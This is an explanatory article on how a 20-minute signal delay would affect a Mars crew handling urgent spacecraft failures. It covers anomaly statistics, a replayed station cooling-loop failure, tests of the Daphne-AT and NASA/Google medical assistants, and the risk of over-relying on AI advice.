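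In *Extreme Problem Solving*, McTigue, Parisi and colleagues imagine the Apollo 13 accident with a signal delay of 20 minutes each way. Some of the rescue would still have worked. Carbon dioxide built up slowly enough that the crew assembled the filter adapter about a day and a half after the explosion, so a 40-minute round trip would have made little difference. The move to the lunar module was much more urgent, and the crew had shut down the command module in under three hours. If people on Earth needed 15 minutes to think, each answer would have taken 55 minutes, and the crew would have received about three in that time.

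Apollo crews normally talked with Mission Control continuously. When Apollo 14 had trouble docking, the crew and the ground exchanged 154 messages in an hour and 44 minutes, or about one every 40 seconds, according to *Safe Human Expeditions Beyond Low Earth Orbit (LEO)* (Valinia, Allen and colleagues, 2022).

Crews still depend on controllers on the ground in emergencies. In June 2024, five thrusters failed on Boeing's Starliner capsule as it approached the International Space Station with two astronauts aboard. Wu's *When Earth Is A Pale Blue Dot* describes how the commander, Butch Wilmore, flew by hand while controllers analysed the failures and tested the thrusters, working close to or beyond their flight rules. They recovered four of the five, and the capsule docked. Wilmore later called the controllers heroes because they knew their systems well enough to make a plan on the spot.

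### How NASA counted urgent problems

The same NASA team tried to estimate how often a Mars crew would need this kind of help. They counted 362 anomalies in the mission reports of the 11 crewed Apollo flights and classed 35 of them as problems needing urgent diagnosis. According to Buckland and colleagues' figures, these 35 consist of incidents NASA's safety office had already marked as significant and others that specialists judged urgent. They add in the paper accompanying their talk that the crew relied heavily on Mission Control to deal with a significant anomaly on 10 of the 11 flights.

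The team searched a database of space station problems that engineers had investigated and found 67 high-priority anomalies up to 2019. Of these, 33 were failures in the station's own systems that needed urgent diagnosis. Such failures averaged 1.7 a year overall, but 3 to 4 a year in the first six years. Engineers call an early period like this "burn-in", when weak parts and design mistakes become apparent.

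The counts depend on what "urgent" means. Valinia and colleagues include anomalies that affect a critical system, use up an essential resource, or involve uncertainty, meaning that no procedure exists, somebody has to work out the cause, and serious consequences may follow quickly. An anomaly doesn't need all of these features to qualify, so a response may already have existed for some of the 33. *Risk trade-space analysis for safe human expeditions to Mars* (Valinia, Folta and colleagues, 2023) treats 1.7 a year as the rate of unanticipated anomalies, but it is safer to read that figure as an upper limit.

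The threshold for classifying an incident as urgent rather than important also changed. McTigue and colleagues, several of whom worked on the later count, had earlier found only 18 urgent incidents among the same 67.

### Projecting the station's record onto a Mars mission

Suppose a Mars mission lasts two and a half years and has urgent anomalies at the station's average rate. The expected number is

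$$1.7 \times 2.5 = 4.25$$

If the anomalies are independent and the rate stays constant, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - e^{-4.25} \approx 98.6\%$$

Valinia and colleagues (2022) say more cautiously that the chance of a serious problem of uncertain origin exceeds 50 per cent during the journey to Mars. The two estimates are broadly consistent, since the same formula gives 76 per cent for the 305-day journey to Mars alone in one of NASA's reference missions.

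Real failures may not be independent, because one can cause another or a bad batch of parts can fail together. This clustering leaves the average number of failures unchanged, but more missions have none. If urgent anomalies always came in pairs, the mission would have about 2.1 pairs on average, and the chance of at least one urgent anomaly would fall to 88 per cent.

It is harder to say whether a Mars ship would have urgent anomalies as often as the early station or the later one. If the station had 3 to 4 a year in its first six years, those years account for 18 to 24 of the 33. That leaves 9 to 15 for the next 13 years, or between 0.7 and 1.2 a year.

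| Assumption | Expected events in 2.5 years | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Station average, 1.7 a year | 4.3 | 98.6% |
| Early station, 3.5 a year | 8.8 | 99.98% |
| The earlier count, 18 events in 19 years | 2.4 | 91% |
| Later station at its lowest, 0.7 a year | 1.8 | 83% |
| Station average, always in pairs | 4.3 | 88% |

Valinia and colleagues expect the higher rate, because a mission of two to three years would fall entirely within the burn-in period. A space agency could reduce this problem by first flying the ship near Earth until the early faults had appeared. A Mars ship would also be much smaller than the station, with fewer parts to fail. But Apollo had an urgent problem about once every three days of flight, compared with once every seven months on the station. Apollo crews used new craft on every flight and spent much of their time on launches, dockings and landings,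 so their record is a poor guide to a long cruise. It does suggest that urgent problems would be more frequent during the busy parts of a Mars mission than they are on average on the station.

The chance of at least one urgent anomaly is high under every assumption in the table, but the chance of one that people on Earth can't help with in time is much less certain. NASA's counts don't include how many of the station's 33 urgent anomalies would have caused serious harm within an hour. If one in ten would have, the expected number during the mission is 0.43, and the chance of at least one is 35 per cent. If one in four would have, that chance rises to 65 per cent.

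Later failures on a Mars mission may also be harder to survive than earlier ones. The station gets new spare parts from Earth, so it usually has most of its spares when something fails. A Mars crew that uses its only spare pump in the first year will have no replacement if another pump fails in the second.

### A cooling failure replayed on the way to Mars

To study the delay's practical effects, the NASA team reworked a real emergency on the station as if it had happened on the way to Mars. They reconstructed the original events from more than 90 documents and asked flight controllers, including one who had dealt with the real failure, whether the Mars version was plausible.

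The station has two external cooling loops, in which pumped ammonia carries heat away. On 11 December 2013 one loop became too cold, and the software stopped its pump. Controllers knew that about half the station's equipment could overheat if the pump stayed off, but restarting it could let the cold ammonia freeze water in a heat exchanger, break the exchanger and leak into the cabin.

*NASA Engineering and Safety Center 2021 Study* (Vera, McTigue and colleagues, 2022) reports six alarms in the first minute and more than 30 in the first half hour. Controllers told the crew to carry on with their normal work. The controllers decided which equipment to move to the other loop and which to switch off, restarted the pump, and commanded a valve to a position that should have let the affected loop warm up.

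The loop stayed cold because the valve was about 30 degrees away from the commanded position. No sensor measured the valve's position, and the software only calculated it from the flow. Controllers tried other remedies for seven days before deciding that astronauts would have to replace the pump unit on a spacewalk. The whole response took 14 days of round-the-clock work.

In the Mars version, the ground is absent for almost the whole first hour:

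| Time after the first alarm | On the spacecraft | On Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 minutes | The crew sorts through the alarms and starts to recover the pump | Screens still show a healthy ship |
| 20 to 35 minutes | The crew continues alone | Controllers see the alarms and work out advice |
| 55 minutes | The first advice arrives | Controllers see what the crew did 20 minutes ago |

The team assumed that one astronaut would carry out the pump procedure, a second would help, and the other two would watch the temperatures. At any step where a station crew would normally ask Mission Control, the astronauts would have to wait at least 40 minutes for an answer or decide for themselves.

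*How Can 4 Astronauts Do the Jobs of 80 Experts?* (Parisi, McTigue and colleagues, 2022) identifies points at which one wrong step could end the mission or kill the crew. The astronauts might not notice that critical equipment was overheating. They might wrongly believe that the valve had moved as commanded and keep pumping dangerously cold ammonia. They might misjudge which of the two dangers was more urgent. For the station, such decisions are shared by about 80 specialists from 22 disciplines, who have over 600 years of combined experience. Valinia and colleagues estimate that a crew of four would have 91 years of combined experience, spread over every system on the ship.

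The exercise has limits as evidence. Its timeline assumes that the crew succeeds, so it shows what the astronauts would have to do but not how often they would succeed. The team also chose the case because it was urgent. Their other case, an oxygen generator that failed in 2010, developed more slowly, and controllers took two days to decide to replace the failed unit with a spare. A Mars crew with enough backup oxygen could have waited for controllers' advice, though it would have wanted to repair the generator sooner because nobody could send more oxygen.

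Experiments with real delays support the general worry, but only roughly. Vera and colleagues summarise earlier studies in which teams took significantly longer to repair failures when messages were delayed. In one, crews with a delay of 300 seconds or more did about as well as crews with no contact. Many of these studies had few participants and simple tasks, and Vera and colleagues list weak controls and poor repeatability among the studies' faults. Most of the studies also cover short exercises, in which an answer that comes an hour late is useless. In a failure like the one in 2013, which took two weeks to resolve, most of the work done on the ground could still reach the crew in time.

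Help on board therefore matters most in the first hour. Valinia and colleagues argue that no single measure can close the gap, whether better engineering, more training, faster communication or AI. Even with more training, each astronaut would have to do the work of 8 to 21 people on the ground. They also judged in 2022 that extending the AI methods of the time would not be enough, and in 2025 Wu still listed software that solves unanticipated problems as the hardest thing to develop. Both judgements predate the strongest models of late 2026. NASA hoped, more modestly, that AI would watch the data, recognise patterns and find the right document, which is roughly what researchers at Texas A&M University tried to build.

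### Daphne-AT

Daphne-AT is an AI assistant for handling failures in life-support equipment, such as the machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. NASA funded the project, and the team tested it in a laboratory and in the Human Exploration Research Analog (HERA), a sealed habitat at NASA's Johnson Space Center where volunteers live as if on a space mission.

It first compares live readings with their normal ranges and alerts the crew when one goes out of range. It then looks for known anomalies that would produce that pattern of readings and offers the procedures for the likely anomaly. The crew decides what to do and carries out the repair.

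For the second and third steps, Daphne-AT uses a knowledge graph, a network of facts whose links state how two things are related. *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions* (Selva, Josan and colleagues, 2022) describes a graph of several hundred items and links. The items are components, the anomalies that affect them, and the procedures for resolving those anomalies. For example, the software can follow links from a rising carbon dioxide reading to a failed carbon dioxide remover, and then to the repair instructions.

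The first version could not use anything the crew noticed. Dutta, Josan and colleagues, in *Virtual Assistants for Anomaly Treatment*, give the example of readings that fit both a clogged filter and a faulty sensor. Suppose a clogged filter is the cause in 60 per cent of such cases and a faulty sensor in the rest. An astronaut looks at the filter and finds it clean. If a clogged filter looks clean 5 per cent of the time and a good one 95 per cent of the time, the chance that the filter is to blame falls to

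$$\frac{0.60 \times 0.05}{0.60 \times 0.05 + 0.40 \times 0.95} \approx 7\%$$

The numbers are made up, but they show how much one check by the crew can change a diagnosis. The first version of Daphne-AT would have kept recommending the filter. The team then began work on a version that prompts the crew to make such checks and uses the results to update its diagnosis.

### Better results in the laboratory than in the habitat

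Josan, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT*, tested the first version of Daphne-AT on 12 people with a background in science or engineering, whose average age was about 25. Each person tried to resolve five anomalies in a session with the assistant and five in a session without it. They worked under time pressure in a computer model of the NASA habitat and followed the habitat's repair procedures.

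| Measure | With Daphne-AT | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalies resolved, out of 5 | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| Mental workload, on a scale to 100 | 46 | 66 |
| Situational awareness score | 5.2 | 4.4 |

The participants also took less time with the assistant. Differences as large as those in anomalies resolved and in workload would each arise by chance only 0.2 per cent of the time. The difference in situational awareness, or how well people felt they understood what was going on, just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. More than 70 per cent of the participants rated the assistant reliable and trustworthy.

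This is a clear result for a small study, equivalent to the 12 people resolving about 49 of 60 anomalies instead of 32. But it doesn't show which of the assistant's three steps helped. Newcomers may gain most from seeing the right procedure on the screen instead of having to find it among many, so an ordinary search tool might have helped nearly as much.

The habitat study was closer to a real mission. Eight crews of four, including NASA engineers, pilots and other professionals, each spent 45 days in HERA. Selva and colleagues describe the plan for the first crew, which entered in October 2021. Each person was to work alone on six anomalies, three of them with the assistant, and then the crew was to work together on six harder ones, again using the assistant for three. Texas A&M Engineering reports that Daphne-AT did not significantly change how long participants took to resolve anomalies.

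Daniel Selva, who led the research, attributes part of the difference from the laboratory results to training and experience. The professionals had more time with the assistant and more practice with the anomalies, and the team could create only a limited number of different anomalies. His explanation is plausible, because someone who has already repaired a carbon dioxide remover has less need of software to find the instructions.

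If that is the main reason, the assistant would help real astronauts least with the failures they had practised, because they would resemble the habitat crews more than the students. It might still help with rare failures, or with skills that had faded after a year in space, but a 45-day study can't show that.

The assistant in the habitat was also harder to use, which is another possible explanation. Dutta and colleagues report that echoes made speech recognition much worse than in the laboratory, that the software confused words such as "two" and "too", and that people needed to talk to it with their hands full. For that campaign, the team gave up on letting people talk to the assistant in ordinary language.

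Time spent on physical work may also have hidden a real gain from the assistant. If a repair takes 25 minutes and only 5 are spent on diagnosis, an assistant that halves the diagnosis time saves 10 per cent of the total. People's repair times differ by more than that, so a study of 32 participants could easily find no significant difference even if the assistant helped a little. An effect as large as the one in the laboratory should have been much easier to detect.

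### Anomalies outside the assistant's knowledge

Neither study appears to have tested an anomaly that was missing from Daphne-AT's knowledge graph. Selva, Dutta and colleagues write in *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions* that they built the graph mainly from procedures used in earlier HERA missions. They also prepared 18 scenarios in which one or more components failed, and the laboratory study drew its anomalies from the same habitat systems and procedures. The team's descriptions do not mention deliberately leaving any scenario out of the graph.

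The tests therefore measured how well people handle foreseen faults when they have better access to the instructions. The scenarios with several failed components come closest to unforeseen faults, but even there, each failure could have had its own entry in the instructions, and the difficulty was recognising them together.

A new kind of failure would affect the assistant's three steps differently. The range check, like many fault-protection rules, responds to effects, so it would still raise an alarm if carbon dioxide rose from a cause nobody had listed. The search for a matching anomaly might find nothing, as when Livingstone on Deep Space 1 fell back on the label "unknown". It might also find a listed anomaly with similar readings, and the assistant could then offer a procedure for a fault the ship did not have.

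The team could test this with little extra work by deleting one anomaly from the graph, causing it in the habitat, and seeing what the assistant proposed and whether the crew believed it.

The isolation in HERA was also milder than it would be on a Mars mission. NASA's *Houston, Do You Copy?* describes a crew on a simulated trip to Mars's moon Phobos, with messages that took up to five minutes each way. A crew that can get an answer in ten minutes has less reason to rely on software than one that must wait 40 minutes.

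### A medical assistant from NASA and Google

An illness can be as urgent as a failed pump, and a crew of four may not include a doctor. NASA and Google have developed the Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant, an experimental tool for the astronaut in charge of medical care. It uses language models to ask about symptoms, suggest a diagnosis and propose treatment when the crew can't consult a doctor on Earth.

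Google described the first results in August 2025. Three doctors, one of them also an astronaut, assessed the assistant with a method that medical schools use to examine students, in which someone plays a patient with a particular complaint. They judged how likely its evaluation and treatment plan were to be correct:

| Simulated complaint | Likely correct |
|---|---|
| Ankle injury | 88% |
| Ear pain | 80% |
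| Flank pain | 74% |

These percentages are the doctors' ratings of three cases, not success rates over many patients, so they don't mean the assistant would treat 88 of 100 injured ankles correctly. A simulated patient also gives consistent answers and doesn't get worse because of a wrong treatment.

All three complaints are common on Earth, where doctors have described them in millions of patients, so a language model has far more to learn from than it would for a new spacecraft's cooling system. But weightlessness changes the body, and an illness in space may not look the way textbooks describe it. Flank pain, which received the lowest score, is a typical sign of kidney stones, and Valinia and colleagues list those among the risks affected by altered gravity.

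The test version also ran on Google's cloud computers. A Mars crew would need a version that could run on board and had information on the drugs and instruments the ship carried. It would be most useful in the first hour of an emergency, because doctors on Earth could still review less urgent problems, such as a sprained ankle, the same day.

### When the assistant is wrong and Earth is 20 minutes away

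Over-reliance means following a system's advice when one's own judgement or a simple check would have shown it to be wrong. The cooling failure shows how a careful crew could do this. If an assistant had read the commanded valve position and told the astronauts that the loop was safe, its advice would have matched both the procedure and their hopes. Mission Control could not have contradicted it for at least 40 minutes.

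A crew may not be able to tell from an assistant's stated confidence that it is wrong, as de Curtò and colleagues' test of language models showed. The favourable ratings in the Daphne-AT laboratory study don't show that a crew would notice the error, because people who trust an assistant after it has helped them may trust it just as much when it is wrong.

Telling a crew to be sceptical is not enough, because doubting good advice also does harm. Suppose an assistant correctly diagnoses 90 of 100 familiar faults but only 20 of 100 unfamiliar ones. One crew always follows its advice. Another crew checks the advice first, and rejects half of the wrong advice but also a tenth of the right advice. When this crew rejects advice, it finds the true cause itself half the time.

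| Type of fault | Assistant right | Crew that always follows | Crew that checks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 90 | 90 | 88 |
| Unfamiliar | 20 | 20 | 39 |

With these made-up numbers, checking leads to two fewer correct diagnoses per 100 familiar cases and 19 more per 100 unfamiliar ones. Familiar faults are far more common in training, so the crew learns there that checking doesn't help, and it would be in the habit of agreeing with the assistant when it met its first unforeseen failure.

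Training could counter this by including sessions in which the assistant is wrong. The Texas A&M team has begun to study related questions. *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2025) examines how an assistant's accuracy and explanations affect its users. A later experiment, *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (2026), examines what people decide when the assistant is unsure of its diagnosis.

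Explanations help most when they include a prediction the crew can test. If an assistant reports that a valve is in bypass and the loop should therefore start to warm up, an astronaut can check the loop's temperature to see whether the prediction is false. On the station, controllers realised about half an hour into the failure that the loop was colder than it should have been after their commands. A crew could make the same comparison without waiting for Earth, as long as the temperature reading did not come from the same calculation as the valve position.

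Aviation has a similar problem with supervision. In Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*, Pritchett points out that pilots can hand authority to an automatic system but remain responsible for the outcome. They have to watch a complex system, notice subtle errors and take over at once. On the way to Mars, the commander would have the same responsibility and would have nobody else to ask during the first hour.

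The crew can depend less on the assistant being right by taking the safer actions first. In the cooling failure, switching off inessential equipment slows the overheating whichever diagnosis is right, and can be reversed later. Restarting the pump is riskier because it can freeze the heat exchanger if the valve has stuck. A crew could therefore switch off equipment on the assistant's advice, send its readings to Earth at once, and then restart the pump while watching the loop's temperature, ready to stop it again. It probably couldn't wait for a reply before restarting, since the real procedure had to begin within the first hour and the first advice from Earth would take 55 minutes to arrive.
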